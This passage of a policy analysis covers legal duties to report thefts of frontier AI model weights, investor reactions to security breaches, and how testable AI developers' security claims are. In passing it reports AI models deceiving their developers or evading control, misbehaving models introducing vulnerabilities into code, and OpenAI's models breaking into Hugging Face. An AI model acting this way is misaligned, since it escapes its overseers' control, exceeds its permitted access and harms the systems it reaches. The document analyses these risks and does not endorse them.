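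Another kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk". The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. A frontier model's weights might well be worth that much. But the harm must come from a frontier model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Human spies copying files don't fit that description. If the spies left the whole break-in to an AI agent, a lawyer could argue that the theft counted, but the developer could reply that it still has its weights and so has lost no property. The law also disregards any fall in the value of a company's shares.

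The other two kinds are a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, neither of which involves an outside thief.

SB 53 still bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements after a theft about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. A developer would therefore have to announce a theft if it had promised to in its framework, but could otherwise stay silent.

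The law's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight thefts that cause only a loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't add to what the developer must report. Protected employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. These provisions don't cover an employee who tells a journalist, although journalists revealed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the unauthorised use of Mythos.

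The version of the RAISE Act that New York originally passed would probably have required the developer to report the hypothetical theft. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered thefts of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no such harm had yet occurred. It would be hard to argue that a foreign government with an unrestricted copy of a frontier model didn't increase that risk. The developer would have had 72 hours to inform the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

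The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, including the condition of death or injury. It lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

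New York kept the shorter deadline of 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that, unlike in California, this period can start as soon as a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This would matter for a theft of weights, because a developer with incomplete logs may never be certain that an intruder copied the weights. The office that will administer the law can also consider additional reporting requirements, so it might try to use regulation to cover thefts that cause no injury.

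### Europe's five-day deadline

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the outcomes that make an incident serious, and the list doesn't mention stolen weights. The outcomes are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

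The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is more specific. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the exfiltration of model weights (their removal from secure storage). Its glossary covers access by any unauthorised actor, which would include a foreign spy. A developer must report a breach even if it only suspects one with reasonable likelihood. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident can count as resolved while the thief still has a copy of the weights, because the developer has to repair the harm only "if possible".

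The developer's lawyers could raise two objections. The first is that the five-day deadline applies when the involvement of a developer's model "led to" a breach, whereas in the hypothetical theft the model was what the thief took. This objection is weak, since the Code names exfiltration by outsiders. The second, stronger objection is that where the Code uses a term that the AI Act defines, the Act's definition prevails, so a theft that caused none of the harms listed in that definition might not be a serious incident. But to rely on this, the developer would have to argue that losing control of its most valuable asset was not serious harm to property.

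The Code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign the Code. A developer that hasn't signed still has a general duty to report serious incidents, but that duty has no five-day deadline and doesn't explicitly mention weights.

The Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Under the Act, it can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

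### What a listed company must tell investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to announce important events in a public notice, Form 8-K. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of that form has covered cybersecurity incidents. A company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must decide without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers any information on the company's systems, so a theft of weights can qualify even if it exposes no personal data and injures nobody.

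Whether a theft is material depends partly on the size of the company. A $2 billion loss would equal 2% of the value of a company worth $100 billion, but only 0.1% of the value of one worth $2 trillion. A technology group that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud computing could therefore more easily call the theft immaterial than a company that sells little except its models. However, the SEC expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitiveness as well as direct costs. A private developer with no duty to file public reports doesn't have to make this judgment.

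The government can also delay an announcement. If the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait up to 30 days. The attorney general can extend this by another 30 days, and by a further 60 in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. The SEC must approve any longer delay.

F5, a US company that makes networking equipment, went through this process after a theft similar to the hypothetical one. According to its SEC filing, it learned on August 9, 2025 that a state attacker had broken into its systems and copied files, including some source code for its main product. The Justice Department approved a delay on September 12, and F5 told the public on October 15, 67 days after it learned of the theft. The case shows that a listed company may have to announce that a foreign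 state stole its intellectual property. But the thief had also taken details of unfixed flaws, so F5 needed to warn customers to update their equipment. A developer that lost its weights would have no similar reason to contact its customers.

Companies sometimes disclose more than the rule requires. Microsoft used Item 1.05 in January 2024 to report that Russian state hackers had read some senior executives' email. It filed the notice a week after detecting the intrusion, before deciding whether it was likely to be material.

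### Laws on critical infrastructure and personal data

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, could eventually cover private developers too. It would give companies 72 hours to report a qualifying incident to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties need a final rule, which was still awaiting White House approval on November 10, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though others can do so voluntarily.

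CIRCIA applies to owners and operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, as Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains. One of them is information technology. CISA's 2024 proposal would have required most large companies in these sectors to report incidents that caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, which would probably have included the hypothetical theft. However, many commenters wanted CISA to narrow the proposal, so the final rule may not cover the theft.

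Every US state also has a breach-notification law that requires companies to tell residents when someone steals their personal information. These laws typically cover a person's name together with a detail such as a social security or bank account number. Weights contain no such records, although a model can memorise fragments of personal data from its training. If an intruder took customer files along with the weights, these laws would apply, but the developer could send the required notices without mentioning the weights.

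### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Maximum penalty | Covers the hypothetical theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weight theft causing death or injury; catastrophic harm; two kinds of model misbehaviour | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
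| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident; the Code names exfiltration of weights | Five days for signatories | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Not required | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably, for signatories |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material incident at a listed company | Four business days after deciding it is material, unless the government grants a delay | SEC and the public | Yes | Depends on the case | If material |
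| CIRCIA (awaiting final rule) | Substantial incident at a covered infrastructure company | 72 hours | CISA | Not required | Subpoena and court action | Depends on the final rule |
| State breach-notification laws | Theft of personal information | Varies | People affected and often state officials | Varies | Varies | No |

California and New York both require developers to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

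### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Under most of these rules, only officials would learn of a theft. A confidential report would still be useful after a theft by a foreign state. Intelligence agencies could look for the stolen copy, warn other developers about the method, and prepare for an adversary that has the model. California's officials can pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's can share them with other government bodies.

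Investors and customers would learn almost nothing from such a report. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms for New York, and publish only anonymised summaries. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which one a summary meant if it mentioned a stolen model, but officials must leave out anything that would compromise national security or a developer's cybersecurity. In Europe, a serious incident can oblige a signatory to update its safety report on the model. The signatory may have to publish a summary of that report, but it can remove details that would weaken its security.

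A law requiring developers to report thefts publicly would strengthen the incentive for good security. In the earlier example, developers detected 30% of thefts, but only 9% of all thefts became public. If every developer complied with a duty to announce the thefts it detected, all 30% would become public, and the yearly exposure gap would rise from about 0.6 percentage points to 2.1. The reputational penalty needed to justify spending $1 billion a year on security would then fall from about $159 billion to about $48 billion. Confidential reporting would leave it at about $159 billion unless regulators penalised weak security.

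Even if every developer complied fully, the share could not exceed 30%, because no duty covers a theft that the developer hasn't noticed. Every deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, becomes aware of it, reasonably suspects it or decides that it is material.

### What breach-notification laws have achieved

Breach-notification laws have made companies reveal incidents they might otherwise have kept quiet. California's came first, in 2003. When criminals obtained personal records from the data broker ChoicePoint, the company at first warned only Californians, whom the law required it to tell. After a public outcry in early 2005, it also notified more than 100,000 people elsewhere, and many other states soon passed similar laws.

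*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested whether these laws prevented harm, using identity-theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, it could compare changes in states that had just passed one with changes over the same period in states that hadn't. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

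That effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The true benefit could be somewhat larger, because people who receive a warning letter may check their accounts and report fraud they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

The laws could have worked in two ways. People who received a letter could protect themselves, for example by closing an account, and companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send letters. Only the second would help with model weights, because nobody can cancel a stolen model. If a reporting duty reduced weight thefts by the same 6.1%, the yearly chance of the weakly secured developer in the earlier example losing its weights would fall from 8% to about 7.5%. The comparison is loose, since having to announce the loss of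 its best model might hurt a developer far more than having to write to customers hurts a shop.

### Why a duty to report needs audits

Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, asked why companies would obey a duty to report breaches to a regulator. In their mathematical model, companies gain little from reporting, so the regulator has to audit them and fine those that don't comply. An audit may find an unreported breach, but it can't establish whether the company concealed it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme found that it may be hard to set a fine that leaves society better off, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help to reduce losses.

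Suppose that reporting a theft would cost a developer $500 million in lost business and unwelcome attention. If an audit has a 10% chance of finding an unreported theft, reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $5 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so concealment would be cheaper even if an audit were certain to uncover it. With a European fine of $900 million, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 56%. This calculation leaves out other reasons to comply, such as respect for the law or fear that an employee will talk. But neither California's law nor New York's provides for routine audits of developers' security, so a developer that hid a reportable theft would mainly have to worry about leaks.

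Enforcement can also make companies less keen to detect thefts. Suppose that discovering an intruder saves the developer $200 million, because it can throw the intruder out before losing anything more. If it must then make a report that costs it $500 million, it ends up $300 million worse off than if it had never looked. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reduce the cost of reporting a little. Confidentiality probably reduces it more. If a confidential report cost only $50 million, the developer would still gain $150 million by looking, though investors would learn nothing about its security.

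A regulator could fine developers for every unreported theft, including thefts they failed to detect. That would give developers a reason to look for thefts, but it would also punish a developer that had monitored its systems carefully and still failed to spot a skilled foreign intelligence service. If the regulator instead fined only proven concealment, a developer could protect itself by keeping poor records. It would be better to audit the monitoring itself. An auditor can check how long a developer keeps its logs, whether the logs cover every machine that holds the weights, and whether anyone investigates the alarms, without establishing what the developer knew about a particular theft.

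## Whether investors penalise weak security

In the earlier worked example, spending $1 billion on strong security was justified only if public exposure of weak security would cost the developer more than $20 billion. Researchers have estimated how much ordinary listed companies lose after a breach, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made it possible to compare those estimates with a frontier developer's market value.

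### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved on some news, beyond what the market's movement explains. Researchers first work out how the share normally moves with the market. *Regulation of data breach publication*, which examined breaches at US healthcare companies, did this over the 120 days before each event, the usual choice. The abnormal return is the part of the share's movement that this relationship doesn't predict:

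abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Beta (β) is how strongly the share responds to the market, and alpha (α) is its average return when the market doesn't move.

Suppose a company's alpha is zero and its beta is 1.2. On the day it announces a breach, the market falls by 1% and its shares fall by 3%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that drop, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early or take time to affect the share price. If the abnormal returns were −0.2% the day before and +0.5% the day after, the total would be −1.5%, or a loss of $1.5 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

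A single fall of that size proves very little. A share that typically moves 2% a day without any breach will typically move about 3.5% over three days (2% × √3). Averaging across 100 unrelated breaches reduces this noise to about 0.35%, so an average fall of 1.5% would stand out clearly. But breached companies often resemble one another, so their shares tend to move together. If their abnormal returns had an average correlation of only 0.05, the noise in the average would be about 0.85%, and the same 1.5% fall could plausibly be due to chance.

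### What breaches have cost listed companies

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) were the first to apply the method to security breaches, using newspaper reports of breaches at listed US companies. They found limited evidence that share prices fell overall. Prices did fall significantly after breaches in which someone gained access to confidential data, but not after other breaches. Model weights are confidential, so this result suggests that investors would care if they were stolen.

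Later estimates range widely. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found an average loss of 2.1% within two days of the announcement. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a loss of about 0.6% by the day after, which then faded. *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough, 2010) examined 77 breaches from 2004 to 2006 and found a significant fall, which was larger for companies that were less open about the details. Johnson, Kang and Lawson (2017) put the average loss at 0.37%, and Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) put it at less than 0.3%. *On the Economic Impact of Information Security Announcements* (Ford, 2023) found only a weak effect across 45 European breaches.

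Much of this evidence may be weaker than it looks. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues collected news headlines about incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.89%. The result was highly significant by the usual test, but not after they allowed for shares moving together and for unusually large price swings around the news. Their best estimate is still a fall of 0.89%, but it could be due to chance.

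Data breaches were the exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. Healthcare companies lost 5.2% on average, while ransomware attacks had no detectable effect.

| Study | Incidents | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | Internet security breaches | −2.1% within two days |
| Acquisti and colleagues | Privacy breaches | About −0.6% by the next day |
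| Johnson and colleagues | Data breaches | −0.37% |
| Richardson and colleagues | Data breaches | Smaller than −0.3% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | All cyber incidents | −0.89%, not significant |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Data breaches only | −1.3% |

A meta-analysis of 63 studies, covering 20,936 announcements, found that breaches lower share prices by an amount that depends on the type of breach, when it happened and the country. Pooling their results reduces random error, but the combined result may still look more certain than it is if most of the studies ignored the links between companies' share prices.

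### Why the estimates differ

Investors' attitudes may have changed over time. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou found that breaches hurt share prices less after the September 11 attacks in 2001 than before them. Maréchal and colleagues studied a later period and found no trend within it.

Results also depend on which dates a study chooses. *Quantifying the Multidimensional Impact of Cyber Attacks in Digital Financial Services*, a review of ways to measure the damage, warns that it is hard to say exactly when an event happened and how many days to count. Tosun (2021) found signs that some traders anticipated the bad news, but found a significant fall only on the day after the announcement, which a study that stopped counting on the announcement day would have missed.

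Longer periods can capture damage that takes time to emerge, but they also include everything else that happens to a company. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that breached companies' shares did 3.5% worse over a year. The result is more believable because breached banks also lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. Still, random daily movements of 2% typically move a share by about 32% over a year of 250 trading days, so even an average of 100 such companies would be uncertain by more than three percentage points.

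Averages also obscure how much breaches vary in cost. Maréchal and colleagues cite a study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, about as much as a typical company's annual IT security budget. A few disasters account for much of the total. The theft of a frontier model would presumably be one of the unusual cases, for which averages are least informative.

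### Customer data and trade secrets

Researchers can only study breaches that somebody has announced, and these mostly involve personal data. *A dataset for accounting, finance and economics research on US data breaches*, for example, draws on 4,552 incidents that a privacy organisation gathered from government agencies and the media, and includes only those at companies listed in New York between 2005 and 2015. Breach-notification laws don't cover stolen product designs, and the SEC's Form 8-K rule on cyber incidents dates only from 2023.

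The samples therefore contain few thefts like that of F5's source code. They may also contain too few serious attacks, since Amir, Levi and Livne found that share prices fell much further after attacks that companies hid and outsiders later exposed than after attacks that companies disclosed themselves.

How investors would react to stolen weights depends partly on why share prices fall after an ordinary breach. Part of the fall reflects direct costs, such as lawsuits, repairs and compensation. The rest is a reputational penalty, which arises because customers, lenders or investors trust the company less. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, concluded that companies that lose customers' information suffer no reputational penalty on average, and that direct costs are the main deterrent. They did find a reputational penalty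 for companies that lost their own employees' information.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found signs of reputational damage in lower credit ratings and weaker sales growth. However, reputational losses are difficult to separate from out-of-pocket costs. If a company loses $500 million in market value and its known costs are $300 million, a researcher may attribute the other $200 million to reputation. If the true costs turn out to be $450 million, reputation accounts for only $50 million. According to the same review of measurement methods, the approach used by Kamiya and colleagues may underestimate out-of-pocket costs.

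A theft of weights would involve few of the usual direct costs. The developer would have no stolen card numbers to replace, and its customers would have little to sue over. If Tanimura and Wehrly are right, investors might barely react. But they might expect a rival to use the stolen model, or a government to restrict the developer's business, and either could cost much more than compensating customers. Some of that harm would occur even if the theft stayed secret. Avoiding that part is a private benefit of security in the investment condition, so treating the whole fall in the share price as a penalty for exposure would count it twice.

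### Whether investors reward what companies say

Gordon, Loeb and Sohail (2010) compared 1,641 companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their security with 19,266 that did not. Companies that disclosed were worth more, other things being equal, and their shares had a narrower gap between buying and selling prices, a sign that investors were less uncertain. This fits the worry that outsiders reward claims about security, but it doesn't show that the claims were false. Good management may also explain both the disclosure and the higher value.

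Lenders to US cities seem to have rewarded higher IT spending after ransomware attacks. Jensen and Paine (2023) found no immediate change in cities' bond interest rates after an attack, but the rates gradually fell over the following 24 months, while the cities spent more on IT. The researchers attributed the fall to a lower risk of further attacks. A city's budget is public, so lenders can at least see that it is spending more. Outsiders have no comparable figure for what a private developer spends on protecting its weights.

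### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page document. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It also warns that others have tried to copy or distil its models, and that a copy could lack Anthropic’s safety controls.

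According to the same summary, Anthropic warns investors that it could face regulatory action, lost business and harm to its reputation if it failed to stop foreign states from accessing or misusing its technology. The warning also covers a "perceived failure", so its reputation could suffer even if its defences hold.

Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and Nolan reports that the company also sees a risk of losing visibility into its own operations as it relies on them more. Misbehaving models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems, and an intruder who exploited one might be harder to notice because fewer employees would know the code well.

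Investors could not use these warnings to tell which developers have strong security. Every frontier developer's weights are attractive to foreign states, so developers with excellent or poor defences could issue the same warning. Both would have a legal reason to do so, because warning investors about a risk makes it harder for them to sue if it materialises. Admitting that theft is possible also does a developer almost no harm when every competitor could say the same.

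The prospectus is more informative about events that Anthropic already knew of. If a company knew of a serious theft and described theft only as a possibility, its investors could sue it for misleading them. Anthropic also admits that its measures for complying with export controls have not always worked and that outsiders have got around them, as CTB with Zhou Zhou report. A developer with a clean record would not include such a specific and unflattering fact. But legal liability can't make a company reveal an intrusion it never noticed. The SEC has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy either, according to the standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

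Few listed AI developers offer a useful comparison. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its share price also reflects its rocket and satellite businesses, so the effect of news about the security of its models would be hard to detect. The same applies to Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. OpenAI would be a better comparison, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms that were working on its listing in September.

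### How large a penalty Anthropic could face

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The $20 billion penalty from the earlier example would have been about 2.1% of that valuation. On November 18 Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The same penalty would have been about 1.3% of the new valuation.

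That happens to be the average fall that Maréchal and colleagues found after data breaches. If investors reacted to a stolen model as they do to a typical data breach, Anthropic would lose about $19.5 billion, almost exactly the amount needed. But the example assumed an exposure gap of five percentage points, and the earlier estimates of how often thefts become public led to much smaller gaps. The penalty needed to justify spending $1 billion a year is then larger:

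| Assumption | Yearly exposure gap | Penalty needed | Share of $965 billion | Share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers announce every theft they detect | 2.1 points | $48 billion | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| One theft in five becomes public | 1.4 points | $71 billion | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| 9% of thefts become public | 0.6 points | $159 billion | 16.5% | 10.6% |

Even at the higher valuation, all three penalties are well above the average fall after a data breach. They are still possible, since healthcare companies lost 5.2% on average. The figures assume strong security costs only $1 billion a year. If it cost $3 billion, even the smallest penalty in the table would rise to $144 billion, or 9.6% of the higher valuation.

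A percentage measured at ordinary companies also may not apply to one as large as Anthropic. An average loss of $1.9 billion at 1.3% implies companies worth around $150 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's value. If a breach costs a large company about the same amount as a smaller one, Anthropic would lose about $1.9 billion, far less than any of these thresholds. Maréchal and colleagues found weak evidence that larger companies lose a smaller percentage. But Anthropic's value depends mostly on its models, so their theft could do it more harm than the loss of customer records does to a retailer, which still has its shops. A percentage is probably the better guide for a developer that sells little else, though the harm might last only until it releases its next model.

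Investors also react strongly to news that has nothing to do with security. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after it reported slower growth for the third quarter. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 4% fall would be $60 billion, three times the penalty in the original example. Investors might therefore prefer that a manager postpone security work if doing so avoided one disappointing quarter.

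A lower share price does most harm when a company needs to raise money. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, by Mowshowitz's account, and the listing raised another $81.3 billion. But it has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, so it will need more money, and a loss of investor confidence could make that money more expensive to raise. Shareholders unhappy with its security could sell their shares, but could do little to replace the people in charge. Under the structure described in the prospectus, a trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

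### The funding round after the April incident

About five weeks after Bloomberg revealed that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's May funding round valued the company above OpenAI for the first time. Someone who believes investors ignore weak security could point to this sequence.

The funding round is poor evidence, because nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the incident. Investors might have valued Anthropic at $985 billion, in which case the incident lowered its valuation by $20 billion, the same as the illustrative penalty. A 2% difference would be impossible to detect in a private negotiation over a company growing so fast. The incident was also much milder than a theft of weights. Large investors may have questioned Anthropic privately and been satisfied with its answers, or they may have agreed the main terms before the news broke.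 One funding round isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's shares now trade daily, which should eventually allow better tests. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they closed just above $97 on their first day, even though US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. That 17% gain was far larger than any security penalty in these examples except the very largest.

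The *Financial Times* report of December 4 on security at OpenAI and Anthropic would have been a natural event to study, but Anthropic's shares had been trading for only about ten days, and such studies usually use 120 days of earlier trading. Even with a longer history, a study of one report about one company could detect only a very large reaction. If the share price moved 2% a day for other reasons, a 1.3% fall could not be distinguished from normal movement.

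## Whether published security claims show actual practice

Until a theft or a leaked review becomes public, investors comparing developers' security have little information except what the developers publish. A claim helps investors most if it names the attackers it covers, cites a standard, comes with evidence and could be proved false.

| Developer | Attackers covered | Standard cited | Evidence offered | Could an outsider prove it false? |
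|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically | Its own ASL-3 | A list of ten controls, with some details redacted | Only if a theft by a covered attacker came to light |
| OpenAI | None named in its 2026 statements on its Astra model | None in those statements | Names of measures, such as encryption | No, though an employee could |
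| Google DeepMind | By implication, those RAND lists under SL2 | RAND's SL2 | Its own word | Only with inside access or after a theft |
| Meta | No particular attacker | None | A few general rules | No |
| xAI | Motivated non-state thieves | Unnamed "appropriate" standards | None | Only if a theft came to light |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None | It makes no claim |

The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dates from 2025, and developers often revise these documents.

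### What Anthropic's "most attackers" leaves out

Anthropic makes the most detailed claim. Under its own ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, it aims for its most capable models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic excluded from this claim state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. Its definition of sophisticated insiders includes the people best placed to steal the weights, since it covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process them or can request temporary access.

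Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard used to exclude fewer insiders from the threats it covers, according to the company's public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2023). Until May 14, 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A revised footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and eight days later it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Outsiders can see from the log that the promise shrank, but anyone who knew only the standard's name would have missed the change.

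A claim to be protected against "most" attackers can also be true when the protection covers little of the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 groups want a developer's weights and 20 of them are states or similarly capable groups. A developer that could stop only the other 980 would be protected against 98% of attackers. But if the 20 accounted for nine-tenths of the expected harm, that protection would address only a tenth of the harm.

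Anthropic's evidence is a list of ten controls. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices. Anthropic also wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards for managing information security. That phrase doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular result, and neither standard tests whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model.

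Anthropic published the list of ten controls again in August 2026. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company redacted caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six. In February, only one item on the list had a marked redaction. Anthropic may have good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but readers now know that most of the controls have limits and can't tell which ones to trust less.

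In the August report, Anthropic also made an unusually plain admission that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of undiscovered flaws. Like the warnings in its prospectus, the admission does Anthropic little harm, since it applies equally to its rivals. The blogger thezvi objected to leaving states out of scope when Anthropic had revealed a new unreleased model in the same report whose theft would be "extremely bad".

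Anthropic's safety roadmap is easier to check because its goals have dates. The company planned to finish the first phase of a project on extreme security, including work on isolated networks, by May 15, 2026. It then moved the deadline to September 30 to put the resources into other security improvements. In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal by building a prototype, though it had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security. Outsiders can see the delay, but only Anthropic can judge whether the prototype was good enough. Anthropic also warned in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

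### Google's security level and OpenAI's list of measures

In 2025 Google said that its protection of Gemini 2.5 was aligned with RAND's SL2. This claim is shorter than Anthropic's and easier to test, because an inspector with access to Google's systems could check them against RAND's list of measures. Anthropic's standard used to work similarly, but the company dropped its lists of required controls in 2026 because it found them "overly rigid". If one of its ten controls lapsed now, Anthropic would not automatically fall short of ASL-3.

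Google's claim has weaknesses too. "Aligned with" is looser than "meets", and outsiders have only Google's word for it. Google also claims less protection than Anthropic, which says it protects against organised criminal groups, a threat RAND places at SL3. An investor who rewarded precision alone would therefore favour Google despite its more modest claim.

Even a publicly known theft might not settle whether either claim was false. Suppose a criminal group's attack succeeds 2% of the time against a highly protected developer and 30% of the time against a poorly protected one. If an observer initially put the chance of poor protection at 10%, one successful attack should raise that to about 63%, which is strong evidence but not proof. The observer would also need to know who the thief was. If the developer blamed a state, the theft would fall outside a claim like Anthropic's, and the developer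 would hold most of the evidence about who was responsible.

OpenAI's recent statements are harder to test. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its forthcoming Astra model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its new controls. When it released the model on September 3, it mentioned "checkpoint encryption" in its *Safety overview* (2026), a checkpoint being a saved copy of a model's weights.

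Neither statement names an attacker, a standard or a test result for weight security. Encryption protects a file stolen without its key, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so security also depends heavily on who can reach the keys and the running machines. An employee could disprove the claim by finding an unencrypted checkpoint, but an outsider would have no way to look for one.

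*Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the release, also omits theft from the dangers it sets out. It describes two ways such a model could cause severe harm through hacking: malicious people could use it, or the model could act without authorisation. Someone running a stolen copy would escape the classifiers, account limits and monitoring that OpenAI describes as safeguards.

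OpenAI's actions are more persuasive than its wording. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls, and it did not restart one large training run until August 28. A company racing its rivals would not lightly accept such a delay. Controls that keep a model from reaching the internet can also make it harder for a thief to send the weights out. However, OpenAI is outsiders' only source for the pause and what changed during it.

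### How little some developers say

Meta and xAI have offered less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, quotes Meta's rule that access to its most dangerous models is "strictly limited to a small number of experts". Meta didn't say how many, so an outsider who learned that 200 people had access couldn't tell whether Meta had broken the rule.

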